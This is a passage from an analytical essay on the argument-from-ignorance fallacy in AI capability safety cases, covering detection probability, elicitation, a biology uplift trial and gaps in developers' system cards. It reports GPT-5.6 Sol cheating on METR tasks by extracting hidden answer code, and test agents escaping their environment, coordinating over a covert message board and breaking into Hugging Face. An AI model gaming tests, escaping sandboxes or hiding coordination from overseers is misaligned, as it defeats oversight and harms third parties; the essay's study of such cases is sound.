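In their 2006 paper, Greenwell and colleagues say an argument commits this fallacy when it supports a claim by citing a lack of evidence that the claim is false. They make an exception for arguments that cite "a sufficiently-exhaustive search for counter-evidence that has turned up none". In their example of the fallacy, a writer claims that the team has identified all credible hazards because there is no evidence of others, but doesn't mention any effort to find them. If the claim is that M lacks a capability, a successful intrusion would be counter-evidence, and the tests are the search for it.

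This exception may explain why the reviewers of the Swiss waste store case withdrew their one charge of arguing from ignorance, though Greenwell and colleagues don't identify the passage or say why the reviewers changed their minds. The engineers did give an absence of evidence as one ground for confidence, saying they had identified no issue that could compromise safety. A reader can't tell from such a statement alone whether the argument is fallacious, because that depends on the investigation behind it.

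Even a good investigation covers only what people can foresee. When the engineers considered how future humans might disturb the waste, they assumed present-day technology or moderate developments of it. Greenwell and colleagues found it hard to see how anyone could avoid this assumption, but noted that unforeseen innovations could invalidate the analysis. A developer who tests M with today's tools makes a similar assumption, though it covers months rather than millions of years.

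### When a failed search counts as evidence

Logic textbooks have long listed the argument from ignorance as an error. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, trace it to John Locke and give the typical example that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. Yet most people would accept that a drug is safe if proper tests have found no side effects. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, conclude that the textbook examples are weak inductive arguments, not unsound ones. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies*, extend this view to circular and slippery-slope arguments, and attribute the fault to the examples' content rather than their form.

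Walton (1995), in *Arguments from Ignorance*, also separates reasonable uses of the argument from fallacious ones. One of his examples, which Hahn and colleagues discuss, is a railway timetable. If the timetable for the 13:00 from London to Newcastle doesn't list Hatfield, a traveller can conclude that the train doesn't stop there, because a complete timetable lists every stop. Philosophers call information that is complete in this way epistemically closed.

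Cummings (2020), in *Arguing from Ignorance*, rewrites a similar example as a valid deduction. If the train stopped at a given station, the timetable would list the stop. The timetable doesn't list it, so the train doesn't stop there. We can rely on the first premise only if the timetable is complete, and on the second only if somebody has read it properly. For M, the first premise would be that if M had any ability to carry out an intrusion, these tests would have revealed it. Developers often leave this premise unstated, and it is much harder to defend than the completeness of a timetable.

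An earlier paper, Cummings (2013), in *Public health reasoning*, applies the same two conditions to scrapie, a brain disease of sheep. In 1987, after studying the question in France for 15 years and reviewing the world literature, Brown and colleagues reported no evidence that people could catch scrapie. Cummings considers this a strong basis for concluding that they can't. Scientists later relied on that conclusion when they assessed the danger to people from BSE, a similar disease of cattle. But the evidence was about scrapie, and people turned out to be able to catch BSE. A developer who cites one model's failures in the safety case for its successor runs the same risk.

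Even a thorough search for the right kind of evidence can be too small to find it. In another of Cummings's examples, a trial of a new drug on 10,000 people reveals no harm, and she thinks the experts can safely conclude that it causes none. But they can rule out only common reactions. If the drug caused a fatal reaction in one person in 20,000, there would be only a 39% chance that the trial included anyone who would have it.

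Completeness also comes in degrees. Hahn and colleagues imagine someone asking whether Smith will come to an office picnic and hearing that he "hasn't said that he's not coming". If nobody has replied to the invitation, Smith's silence is no reason to expect him. If everybody has replied, he must be coming. In between, the more people have replied, the more confident one can be that he is coming. That confidence depends on how likely the organiser would have been to hear if Smith had declined.

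### Model M and the detection probability

For a capability test, the corresponding quantity is the detection probability: the chance that the tests would have revealed the capability if the system had it. Call it d, and let h be the probability, before testing, that M has the capability. Assume for now that a system without the capability never appears to succeed. M can then record no successes in two ways. Either it lacks the capability, which has probability 1 − h, or it has the capability and the tests missed it, which has probability h(1 − d). After tests without a success, the probability that M is capable is therefore

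h(1 − d) / [h(1 − d) + (1 − h)].

Suppose that a reviewer begins by thinking M 30% likely to be capable.

| Detection probability | Probability that M is capable after no successes |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 18% |
| 0.2 | 26% |
| 0 | 30% |

In every row, the developer could truthfully report that it had found no evidence of the capability. The odds that M is capable start at 3 to 7. A search without a success multiplies them by 1 − d, where d is the detection probability, so it is evidence of absence in proportion to d. If d is 0.9, the odds fall by 90%, and if d is 0.2, they fall by 20%.

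Lowering the probability that the system is capable from 30% to 1% takes a very good search, with a detection probability of nearly 98%. The result also depends on the starting probability. After a search with a 90% detection probability, a reviewer who started at 70% should still think the system 19% likely to be capable, while one who started at 5% can go down to 0.5%. Because reviewers will start from different probabilities, a developer helps them more by estimating and defending the detection probability than by announcing a final verdict.

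The estimate of the detection probability has to allow for everything that could make a capable system fail, including an unsuitable proxy task. Among the 100 imaginary AI systems discussed earlier, 40% of those that could break into a network failed the proxy. If the proxy caused those failures, better prompting can't raise the detection probability above 0.6, and the reviewer who starts with a 30% probability that the system has the capability can't lower it below about 15%. Similarly, the statistical upper bounds on M's success rate apply only to the prompts, tools and budget that the developer used.

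Two searches can be much better than one, but only if they would fail for different reasons. Suppose the 20 tasks and the 40 hours of red-teaming each had a detection probability of 0.5. If the searches are independent, their combined detection probability is 0.75, and finding nothing in either lowers the probability that M has the capability from 30% to about 10%. But all of M's runs used the same prompt format. If a bad format would have hidden the capability from both searches, the red-teaming adds nothing, and the probability stays at 18%, the same as after the tasks alone.

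Tests can also produce false successes, for instance when a model has seen the solution during training. Hahn and colleagues include these in their version of the calculation. If a system is 50% likely to be capable, the detection probability is 50%, and 5% of incapable systems appear to succeed, one success raises the probability of capability to 91%. A failure raises the probability of incapability only to 66%. This is why people rightly find a demonstration more convincing than a failure. A failure can be more convincing than a success if the test rarely misses a capability but often produces false successes.

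In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer objects to the view that absence of evidence counts only when one strongly expected to find some, because scientists who study the distant past argue from missing evidence that they typically didn't expect to find. The formula is less strict than the view Brewer rejects, since even a detection probability of 0.2 shifts the odds a little. Brewer proposes that missing evidence is useful because it gives scientists a framework for investigating related hypotheses. A hundred failures likewise give M's developer a reason to find out whether the prompt format or the tool interface was at fault, and the answer would change the detection probability.

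### Estimating the quality of a search

Testers need evidence beyond an empty result to estimate how likely a search was to find an ability if the system had it, because a poor search and a good one can both find nothing. They can run the search on systems already known to have the ability and see how often it detects the ability. They can also check how often a later, more determined search found something that an earlier search of the same kind had missed.

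Another way to estimate how many fallacies a search missed is to compare the findings of two people who searched independently. In Greenwell and colleagues' study, reviewer A found 10 fallacies in the whole-airspace case and reviewer B found 8, with 4 in common, so A found half of the fallacies that B found. If they worked independently and every fallacy was equally easy to notice, A's 10 were about half of the total. The case then contained about 20 fallacies, of which both reviewers missed about six. Some fallacies are harder to notice than others, so the true number may well be higher.

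Ecologists use the same method to count animals, and it works only if the searchers find something. If two red teams both report that M never completed an intrusion, they have no finds to compare. They could instead compare the lesser abilities each team discovered, such as gaining access to one machine. A small overlap would be a sign that neither team had seen most of what M can do.

These estimates are all rough. A system may also underperform when people test it, which would lower the detection probability of a search that works well on other systems. If the developer thinks its detection probability is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.2, it should use the average, 0.55. A search that finds nothing then lowers a 30% starting estimate that the system has the capability to 16%. Reporting 4% would assume that the detection probability is 0.9.

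### Elicitation as the search

Most of the search for an ability in an AI system consists of elicitation, the effort to bring out the system's best performance. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes how the UK government's testers do this. They may write prompts that encourage the model to break a problem into parts, give it a command line and internet access, have it produce several answers and choose the best, or set up several copies of it to criticise each other's work. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times the computing power would.

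The institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and found existing practice inconsistent. Its testers now follow a checklist. They establish a baseline, run a pilot study, detect and fix egregious failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and try every available prompting technique. They also share both negative and positive results so that colleagues don't repeat work. A completed checklist is good evidence of effort, but it doesn't measure the detection probability, because testers could complete every item and still miss a technique invented later.

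How much elicitation is enough depends on whose behaviour the claim is about. The AI Security Institute points out that malicious users differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and how much computing power they can afford. Forty hours of testing by four competent red-teamers might be enough to find what a bored teenager could do with M, but not what a well-funded criminal group could do.

A model's test score can depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. Suppose testers give a model 100 puzzles through a standard harness they use for every company's models, and it solves 60. With a second harness, which helps this model keep track of what it has already done, it solves 95.

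The first score is the right one for comparing models, because every model gets the same harness, but a tester who wants to know what this model can't do should use the second. A tester who saw only the first score and concluded that the model couldn't solve the other 40 puzzles would have been wrong about at least 35 of them.

M's developer used one prompt format and one computing budget for every run, which made the runs easy to compare but the search narrow.

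### The dispute over upper bounds

Some researchers think that no amount of capability testing can support the claim that a system lacks a capability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on what a system can do, but not upper bounds. If a model finds a vulnerability, we know it can do at least that. If it fails, it might still succeed with further training, better scaffolding or a new way of interacting with it, and testers have no principled way to tell whether they have seen its best performance.

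Barnett and Thiergart's main example is GPT-4 Turbo's performance on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws. The model at first exploited only 5% of one common type of memory flaw. With different scaffolding from Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when given several. They add that a model with partial skill at each component of a dangerous task might acquire the rest from information in its prompt, so even failure at every component may not be reassuring.

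The standard inability argument by Clymer and colleagues and the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues are both meant to support a bounded claim: this system, in this deployment, won't give these people this ability. Defenders of inability arguments don't claim to have found the limit of what a system could ever do. Both versions require evidence that the testers elicited the system's abilities well. On this view, if testers have tried hard enough and still failed, they have good reason to think the users in question would fail too.

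The two sides partly agree. Defenders accept that a weak search proves little. Among the critics, Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accept that evaluations could in principle assess the risk of misuse, if the testers are better than the attackers at finding dangerous abilities. They explain how testers could gain this advantage, for example by using versions of the model that have no safety training, or by training the model further for the dangerous task.

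Defenders and critics disagree about one premise, that testers can have good grounds for believing they have brought out at least as much ability as will matter after release. Defenders think a developer can sometimes establish this. Barnett and Thiergart consider it "extremely likely" that current evaluations overlook important threats or fail to bring out the relevant abilities. They also think testers would lose their advantage in bringing out abilities if the developer published the model's weights or somebody stole them, and that testers may never have had this advantage over a government with large resources and secret expertise.

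For misuse by people of limited skill, the defenders have the stronger argument. Nobody can tell when elicitation is optimal, but a bounded claim only requires the testers to do better than the attackers for as long as the claim is supposed to hold. The example of GPT-4 Turbo shows that developers should not assume a high detection probability without evidence, but it doesn't show that every search is poor. The first figure was a benchmark score with scaffolding that turned out to be inadequate, and a developer who had relied on it would have had a very low detection probability. A developer who had tried several kinds of scaffolding, including the best that outsiders had built, would have had a higher one.

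The argument is much harder to make for a system that might act harmfully on its own. Testers can't aim to outdo a particular group of attackers, because the system could use abilities that no human has managed to bring out. Barnett and Thiergart argue that further training only partly solves this, since testers can't train a model on examples of techniques that humans haven't discovered. A developer can therefore defend a claim of incapability only if the system falls very far short of the task, as GPT-2 does, and not if it nearly succeeds at several parts of it.

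### A trial with no significant difference

A capability test can also be an experiment on people. Hong and colleagues tested whether language models help novices with practical biology. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together modelled how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Neither group received protocols or technical guidance. The staff who assessed the work didn't know which group it came from.

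The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

Concluding that language models give novices no uplift, meaning no improvement over what they could do without AI, because an experiment found no significant difference would be an argument from ignorance. *Presumptive Reasoning and the Pragmatics of Assent* (1998) describes significance testing itself as an argument from ignorance. Researchers keep the starting assumption of no difference because the data did not meet a high standard of proof against it. How strongly that result supports the assumption depends on the experiment's power, which is the probability that it would detect a difference if there were one.

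The trial had much less statistical power than Hong and colleagues had planned. They had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group to finish, and with about 75 people in each group they would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. But the tasks proved much harder than expected. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

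Suppose that, before the trial, someone thought language models were equally likely to make no difference or to double the odds. Learning only that the difference was "not significant" should lower their probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%. The actual numbers should lower it further, to about 30%, because the group with language models did slightly worse. That is some evidence against a doubling, but a 30% chance is still too high to dismiss.

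People with language models finished 0.79 times as often as those without, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model, which allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that, for a typical task of this kind, language models multiply the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit is the same as before by coincidence.) They estimated an 85.5% probability that the models help at all. They had not planned this analysis, so it deserves less weight, although other versions of the model gave broadly similar results.

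The number of people who finished also left out much of the progress people made. In cell culture, 68.8% of those with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (p = 0.059), and the first group succeeded about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, more people in the group with language models got that far than in the group without.

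The trial supports the claim that mid-2025 language models probably didn't raise novices' success rate on a typical task in a fully equipped laboratory by a factor of more than about 2.6. Hong and colleagues call the likely benefit modest. Anyone making a safety case would still have to explain why an increase that large would be acceptable. Whether it would be depends on how many people would try and what else would stop them.

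Elicitation also limits this claim. Participants had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for the model to examine. Such clumsy use is part of what the trial should measure if the claim is about ordinary novices, but it lowers the detection probability if the claim is about the most that anyone could get out of the models. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. Participants got access to the newest models in the trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, only in the second half.

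### "We cannot rule it out"

Developers sometimes do the opposite of arguing from a clean record and add safeguards because they can't rule out a dangerous capability, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. This can look like the same fallacy in reverse. Claiming that M is capable because nobody has shown that it isn't would be like believing in ghosts because nobody has disproved them. Hahn and colleagues suggest that arguing from a lack of evidence against something to its existence may be the true fallacy of arguing from ignorance, although they think even this can be sound if the available information is complete enough.

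But a developer can treat M as capable without claiming that it is. The developer is following a rule for how to act, and can do so while believing that the danger is probably absent, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire.

For example, suppose the safeguards cost one unit and would prevent a loss of 100 units if M is capable. They are worth having if the probability that M is capable is above 1%. A reviewer who starts with a probability of 30% should lower it to about 4% after a search with a 90% chance of detecting the capability finds nothing. The reviewer should conclude that M almost certainly lacks the capability, but that the developer should still apply the safeguards. These conclusions are consistent because the first depends only on the evidence, while the second also depends on the cost of the safeguards and the size of the loss they would prevent.

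Public health has a similar debate about chemicals that may harm children's development. *Taking action on developmental toxicity* calls it an appeal to ignorance to assume that something is harmless because nobody has proved it harmful, and argues that society should act on the preponderance of the evidence without waiting for proof beyond reasonable doubt. Even the preponderance standard, which means more likely than not, would be too demanding for the most severe dangers, and M, at 4%, would be far below it.

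"We cannot rule it out" is a bad rule for deciding when to apply safeguards if it is taken literally. No search is certain to find a capability that exists, so nobody can completely rule out any capability in any system, and developers would have to treat even GPT-2 as capable of anything. The phrase is useful only if the developer says how probable the capability would have to be to justify safeguards. That threshold should reflect the safeguards' drawbacks, which may include blocking legitimate work by biologists and security specialists.

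The fallacy does occur if someone later cites the precaution as evidence that the model is dangerous. "The company applied its strictest safeguards, so the model must be dangerous" treats a decision about risk as a fact about the model. OpenAI avoided this mistake with GPT-6 Astra. It first said only that it could not rule out the Critical level of cyber capability, and when it later said that Astra had reached this level, it had evidence from successful attacks.

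## Omission of key evidence and of counter-evidence

An argument commits the fallacy of omission when it leaves out evidence that the inference depends on. The developer of Model M reported 100 failures but not how often M gained access to a machine and then stalled. If that happened only once, the developer's conclusion may well hold, but if it happened sixty times, one better prompt may be enough for M to complete an intrusion.

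Sometimes the developer has the evidence but doesn't report it. M's developer could count the stalls from its own logs. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) describes a real case in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic called its simulated-network challenges key indicators of catastrophic risk, but for one group of three networks it said only that Opus 4 had "generally higher performance" than an earlier model, which had passed two of the three.

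In other cases nobody has collected the evidence. M's developer never tried a second prompt format, so it has no result to publish and would have to run more tests to get one.

A developer may also know of a result that counts against its claim and not discuss it. Greenwell and colleagues list this as a separate fallacy, ignoring available counter-evidence. Stein-Perlman found an example in Anthropic's use of LAB-Bench, a benchmark of practical biology research. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said that it no longer considered its LAB-Bench test valid for ruling out dangerous capabilities, because scores had come too close to the maximum. Its report on the next generation said that the models were below the threshold and did not mention the earlier verdict. To fix this, Anthropic would have to explain why that verdict no longer applied or stop relying on the test, rather than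 add more data.

### Omission or brevity

Most of what a report leaves out doesn't matter. An omission matters if the missing item could change the conclusion. To check this, a reader can assume the least favourable value the item could plausibly have and see whether the conclusion still holds.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in CVE-Bench, a benchmark of flaws in web applications, because it had trouble setting up the other six. OpenAI used the benchmark to help decide whether its GPT-5.6 models had "High" cyber capability, and concluded that they did. Six more failures would hardly have changed that conclusion, since the strongest of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had solved 96.7% of another set of hacking challenges. But if a developer cited CVE-Bench to show that a model can't exploit such flaws, leaving out six challenges would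 matter a great deal, because a model that failed the 34 that were run might still solve all six, which make up 15% of the benchmark.

Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, calls the same card a "light read" and says it lacks a lot that Anthropic's cards contain. That is a reason to look for omissions, but a card's length doesn't show whether it includes the evidence its argument needs.

Engineers can check for some omissions systematically. *Preventing Omission of Key Evidence Fallacy in Process-based Argumentations* (Ul Muram, Gallina and Gómez Rodríguez) covers arguments that a developer followed the process laid down in a safety standard. The standard specifies what evidence the reviewer should expect. For a claim of incapability, the reviewer has to work out what evidence to expect from the argument itself.

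### What a reader needs from a test report

| Item | What a reader can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| Threshold, fixed in advance | Whether any score would have counted against the claim |
| Human baselines | Whether people who can do the dangerous work would score higher |
| Number of attempts | How high the success rate could be despite the failures |
| Tools and budget | Whether attackers could give the model more than the testers did |
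| Scoring rules | Whether "failure" includes refusals, partial success or cheating |
| Excluded runs | Whether the remaining results are typical |
| Results from outside testers | Whether another team would have found more |

It matters when the threshold was set, because a developer who has already seen the score can set the bar just above it. Readers also need a baseline to interpret the score. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests related to weapons of mass destruction, without comparing them to human scores. Stein-Perlman couldn't tell whether DeepMind believed that the model was weaker than a human expert, or that it would be safe even if it was stronger.

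Allowing more attempts can also raise a score substantially. DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then got about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow the model several attempts. Neither figure is wrong, but the second is closer to what a user could get by trying repeatedly and keeping the best result.

The same model can score above or below a threshold depending on the scoring rule. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge and a threshold of 80%. Models refuse to answer some of the questions. According to the GPT-5.6 card, an earlier model, GPT-5.4, scored 65% when OpenAI counted refusals as wrong and 83.8% when it counted them as right. The higher figure is safer to use for a claim of incapability, because somebody may find a way around the refusals.

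Irregular, one of the outside testers for GPT-5.6, disclosed that it ran nine challenges of the hardest grade on Sol, compared with twelve on the older GPT-5.5, because some of the devices it needed were not always available. Sol failed all nine. This disclosure lets readers allow for the possibility that Sol would have solved some of the challenges it was not given.

Outside results can also show how much a score depends on the tester. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 from its successor. METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. The difference between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but Stein-Perlman objects that it should have explained why.

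All seven items concern the test itself. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also asks evaluators to state which harm they have in mind, who would cause it, what resources that person or group already has, and which obstacle the model would remove. Without this information, a reader can't judge whether the threshold is in the right place.

### Three claims from 2025

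Stein-Perlman's main complaint is that AI companies published results without explaining why the results indicated safety. In biology, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, which implies that they were not there yet. For the model o3, the argument must have been roughly this:

1. o3 did well on one written biology test, and matched or beat human experts on three others.
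2. A model that could give novices meaningful help would have done better still.
3. So o3 can't yet give novices meaningful help.

OpenAI did not state the second premise, and the premise is implausible because a novice would probably find expert-level advice helpful. A defender could argue instead that the tests leave out hands-on work, but OpenAI would still need other evidence for its claim.

OpenAI's cybersecurity claim was that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, and that they could not solve realistic network scenarios unless testers gave them the solution code. Deep Research, an OpenAI system for long research tasks, had solved 70% of the professional challenges without internet access. The first part of the claim therefore depends on the premise that a dangerous system would solve more than 70%, and OpenAI didn't say what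 score it considered sufficient. The second part is better evidence, since OpenAI at least specified what the models failed to do. OpenAI could have based the claim on the scenarios alone if it had argued that any dangerous system could solve them.

Anthropic thought that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities. It concluded that Claude Sonnet 4 was below the threshold for them partly because it repeatedly observed that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. This assumes that the threshold lies between the two models. If Opus 4 was far above it, Sonnet 4 could be above it too. Anthropic did report test scores and thresholds for Sonnet 4, but according to Stein-Perlman it mostly didn't explain what the thresholds meant or which tests its conclusion depended on.

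These criticisms of the reports do not show that any of the models was dangerous. Stein-Perlman allows that some of the companies' choices may have been better justified than their published summaries suggest. One reader of the post defended the high thresholds by arguing that real work requires long-term memory and continuous learning, while tests don't. A company that believes this could say so, and reviewers could then examine the claim.

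### What the 2026 cards supply

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 fills much of the gap in biology by giving a threshold for each test and the source of that threshold.

| Test | Level tested for | Threshold | Best GPT-5.6 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | High | 31% (80th-percentile expert) | 55.5% |
| Errors in published protocols | High | 54% (80th-percentile expert) | 43.5% |
| Practical laboratory knowledge | High | 80% (experts' most common answers) | 84.1%, counting refusals as correct |
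| Errors in unpublished protocols | High | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | 48.0% |
| Predicting how well virus shells package | Critical | 0.600 (expert guidance) | 0.529 |
| Predicting which proteins bind | Critical | 30% (survey of 20 experts, staff judgement) | 7.6% |
| Designing DNA sequences | Critical | 90% (survey of 20 experts, staff judgement) | 13.7% |

OpenAI treats the models as High because they passed three of the four thresholds for that level. It does not treat them as Critical, the level at which a model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, because they passed none of the three thresholds for that level.

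The argument about Critical is the weaker of the two. Its thresholds are based mainly on expert opinion instead of measured human performance, and OpenAI calls the first threshold preliminary. The card doesn't say whether OpenAI chose the thresholds before it saw the scores, or what it would have concluded if a model had passed one of the three.

The protein test also shows how much can depend on an unreported scoring rule. In each task, exactly one of five candidate proteins binds to the target, but the model isn't told how many do. It gets four attempts. The card omits how an answer is scored if it names the right candidate together with a wrong one. If only the exact answer counts, picking one candidate at random will be right 20% of the time, and at least once in four attempts 59% of the time. Sol scored 7.6%. Under that rule, the most likely explanation is that it often named several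 candidates or none, and a user who told it to choose exactly one might get much better results.

In other areas the card has the same gaps that Stein-Perlman found in 2025. It says that none of the models reaches High in AI self-improvement and describes five tests, but gives no score that would have counted as High. In one test, models have to find bugs in OpenAI's own research experiments, and the card says they still solve only some of the difficult cases. This result supports the claim that no model reaches High only if a High model would solve nearly all of those cases, and a model could speed up research a good deal while solving fewer.

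To rule out Critical cyber capability, OpenAI had Sol look for flaws in widely used, well-protected software. Sol produced no working exploit of critical severity in any of the projects. The card doesn't give the number of projects or runs. If OpenAI had picked three projects at random, the 95% upper confidence limit on Sol's success rate across similar projects would be 63%. With thirty, it would be 9.5%. To its credit, OpenAI does report counter-evidence. Sol ran research campaigns lasting several days and in some cases gained partial control over how a program behaved. OpenAI also warns that all its evaluations give only a lower bound on what the models can do. This is correct, but it applies equally to every test, so it doesn't help a reader judge how much this one may have underestimated Sol.

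Anthropic's comparison of Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1 is more reassuring than the comparison of Sonnet 4 with Opus 4, because Anthropic had already judged Mythos 5.1 to be below the threshold. But Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic never stated which results would have changed its verdict on Mythos 5.2, and Stein-Perlman had made almost the same complaint before.

### One model, three time horizons

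A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) tried to measure it for GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test consisted of over 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested using the same harness. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depends heavily on how the runs with cheating are treated.

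| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (discards the runs) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails two honestly and cheats on six. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 50% if the six tasks are dropped. Counting cheating as failure implicitly assumes that the model would have failed all six tasks without cheating, and counting it as success assumes that it would have solved them all. Dropping the tasks assumes that they were no harder for the model than the other four, which is doubtful, since a model may be most likely to cheat when it is stuck. When METR dropped the cheating runs, it had no data left for several of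 its most informative long tasks.

METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. A report that gave only the first would make Sol look roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. If a developer had to show that Sol's horizon was below a 40-hour working week, the first figure would support the claim and the other two would contradict it.

Cheating on a test is sometimes evidence of the capability a model is said to lack. Extracting hidden source code from a test environment, for example, is a small act of hacking. Scoring it as a failure may be right for measuring programming ability, but in an argument that the model can't hack, it would discard counter-evidence.

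METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI's card cites this conclusion and reports that METR didn't consider the time horizon robust. It leaves out the three figures, probably for brevity, since it links to METR's full report. METR's conclusion is not independent confirmation of OpenAI's own tests, because it rests partly on OpenAI's scores.

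### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI said that the agents ran on several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, and that it had made all of them less likely to refuse hacking tasks. According to the GPT-5.6 card, published that month, the models could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets in testing. OpenAI wrote in its August report on the incident that autonomous agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments" (quoted in Small, 2026).

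The break-in was a defeater that appeared after the card was published on 9 July, so OpenAI could not have mentioned it there. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the attack peaked from 11 to 13 July and that OpenAI learned on 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided that the evaluation could continue. So twelve days before the card appeared, some people at OpenAI knew that agents under test had got further in a real network than anyone had intended. Even if the people who wrote the card never heard about this, a company should search its own incident records before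 claiming that a system lacks a capability, because readers will assume that it has.

The intrusion does not by itself refute the claim about Sol. The unreleased model led the attack, and Forlini reports that some runs had computing budgets far beyond those of OpenAI's public products. About 1,200 agents communicated on the message board, and some 700 of them took part in the attack. One copy of Sol with an ordinary budget might not have achieved anything similar. To defend the claim, OpenAI could say what Sol contributed, or it could limit the claim to single agents with ordinary budgets and explain why users won't be able to run hundreds together.

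M's developer would have to address the same evidence, because its claim is about whether M can break into a company's network. If M is a small, old model that scores far below Sol on the same tests, a sentence saying so may be enough. But if M is comparable to Sol, a safety case that cites 100 failures without mentioning the incident omits available counter-evidence.

OpenAI has not published the prompt that it gave the agents, which would help readers judge how much of the attack originated with the agents. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an independent analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. If their account mentions no earlier trouble, that is therefore not evidence that there was none. CSIS cites a timeline in which models in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits weeks before the attack.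 After OpenAI fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training, the agents set up their communication channel again within days.

### Evidence that a developer can't publish

Developers have good reasons to keep some evidence private. Publishing exactly where a model's advice on a biological weapon went wrong could help someone correct the errors, and details of training or testing can be valuable to competitors. OpenAI, for example, has written four scenarios for new kinds of biological threat and does not publish them because they could be dangerous.

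A developer can disclose that such evidence exists while keeping its contents secret. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI states the number of scenarios and reports that independent experts gave feedback on them. It also reports showing them to selected outside parties, whose input led to six new test tasks. A reader can't check the scenarios but knows what part they play in the argument. CSIS similarly recommends that developers disclose enough about methods and limitations for others to audit the work, without publishing instructions for misuse or putting intellectual property at risk.

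Confidentiality is also a weak reason to withhold most of the details a reader needs. Nobody could learn to build a weapon from a threshold, the number of attempts or the rule for counting refusals. A computing budget may be commercially sensitive, but the developer can say whether it exceeded what a customer could buy.

A weakness of private review is that the developer usually sets the terms. METR evaluated Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published report. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result, and that both sides informally understood OpenAI's review to be about confidential information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, so METR tells readers not to regard the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Including this warning was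 good reporting, because readers would otherwise have trusted the evaluation too much.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers work with METR to produce evidence about their internal use of AI and share it with the public. Of the 15 model evaluations listed there, METR carried out 12 in partnership with the developers. The other three, which had no company involvement, were all of DeepSeek or Qwen models. METR accepts no payment for this work, although companies have given it free access to their models.

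M's developer could withhold every transcript in which M gained access to a machine and still report how many such transcripts there were. It could also report who outside the company had read them, whether those readers thought M was close to completing an intrusion, and whether the developer could have stopped them from saying so.

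## Vague claims and untested combinations in a published case

Even if a developer publishes every test result and readers agree on what happened in each test, they can disagree about whether the results support a vague conclusion. Suppose M's developer releases the logs of all 100 attempts and concludes that M poses "no serious cyber risk". One reader takes this to mean that M couldn't steal a small company's customer records, and another that it couldn't shut down a power grid.

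### Words without limits and words with two meanings

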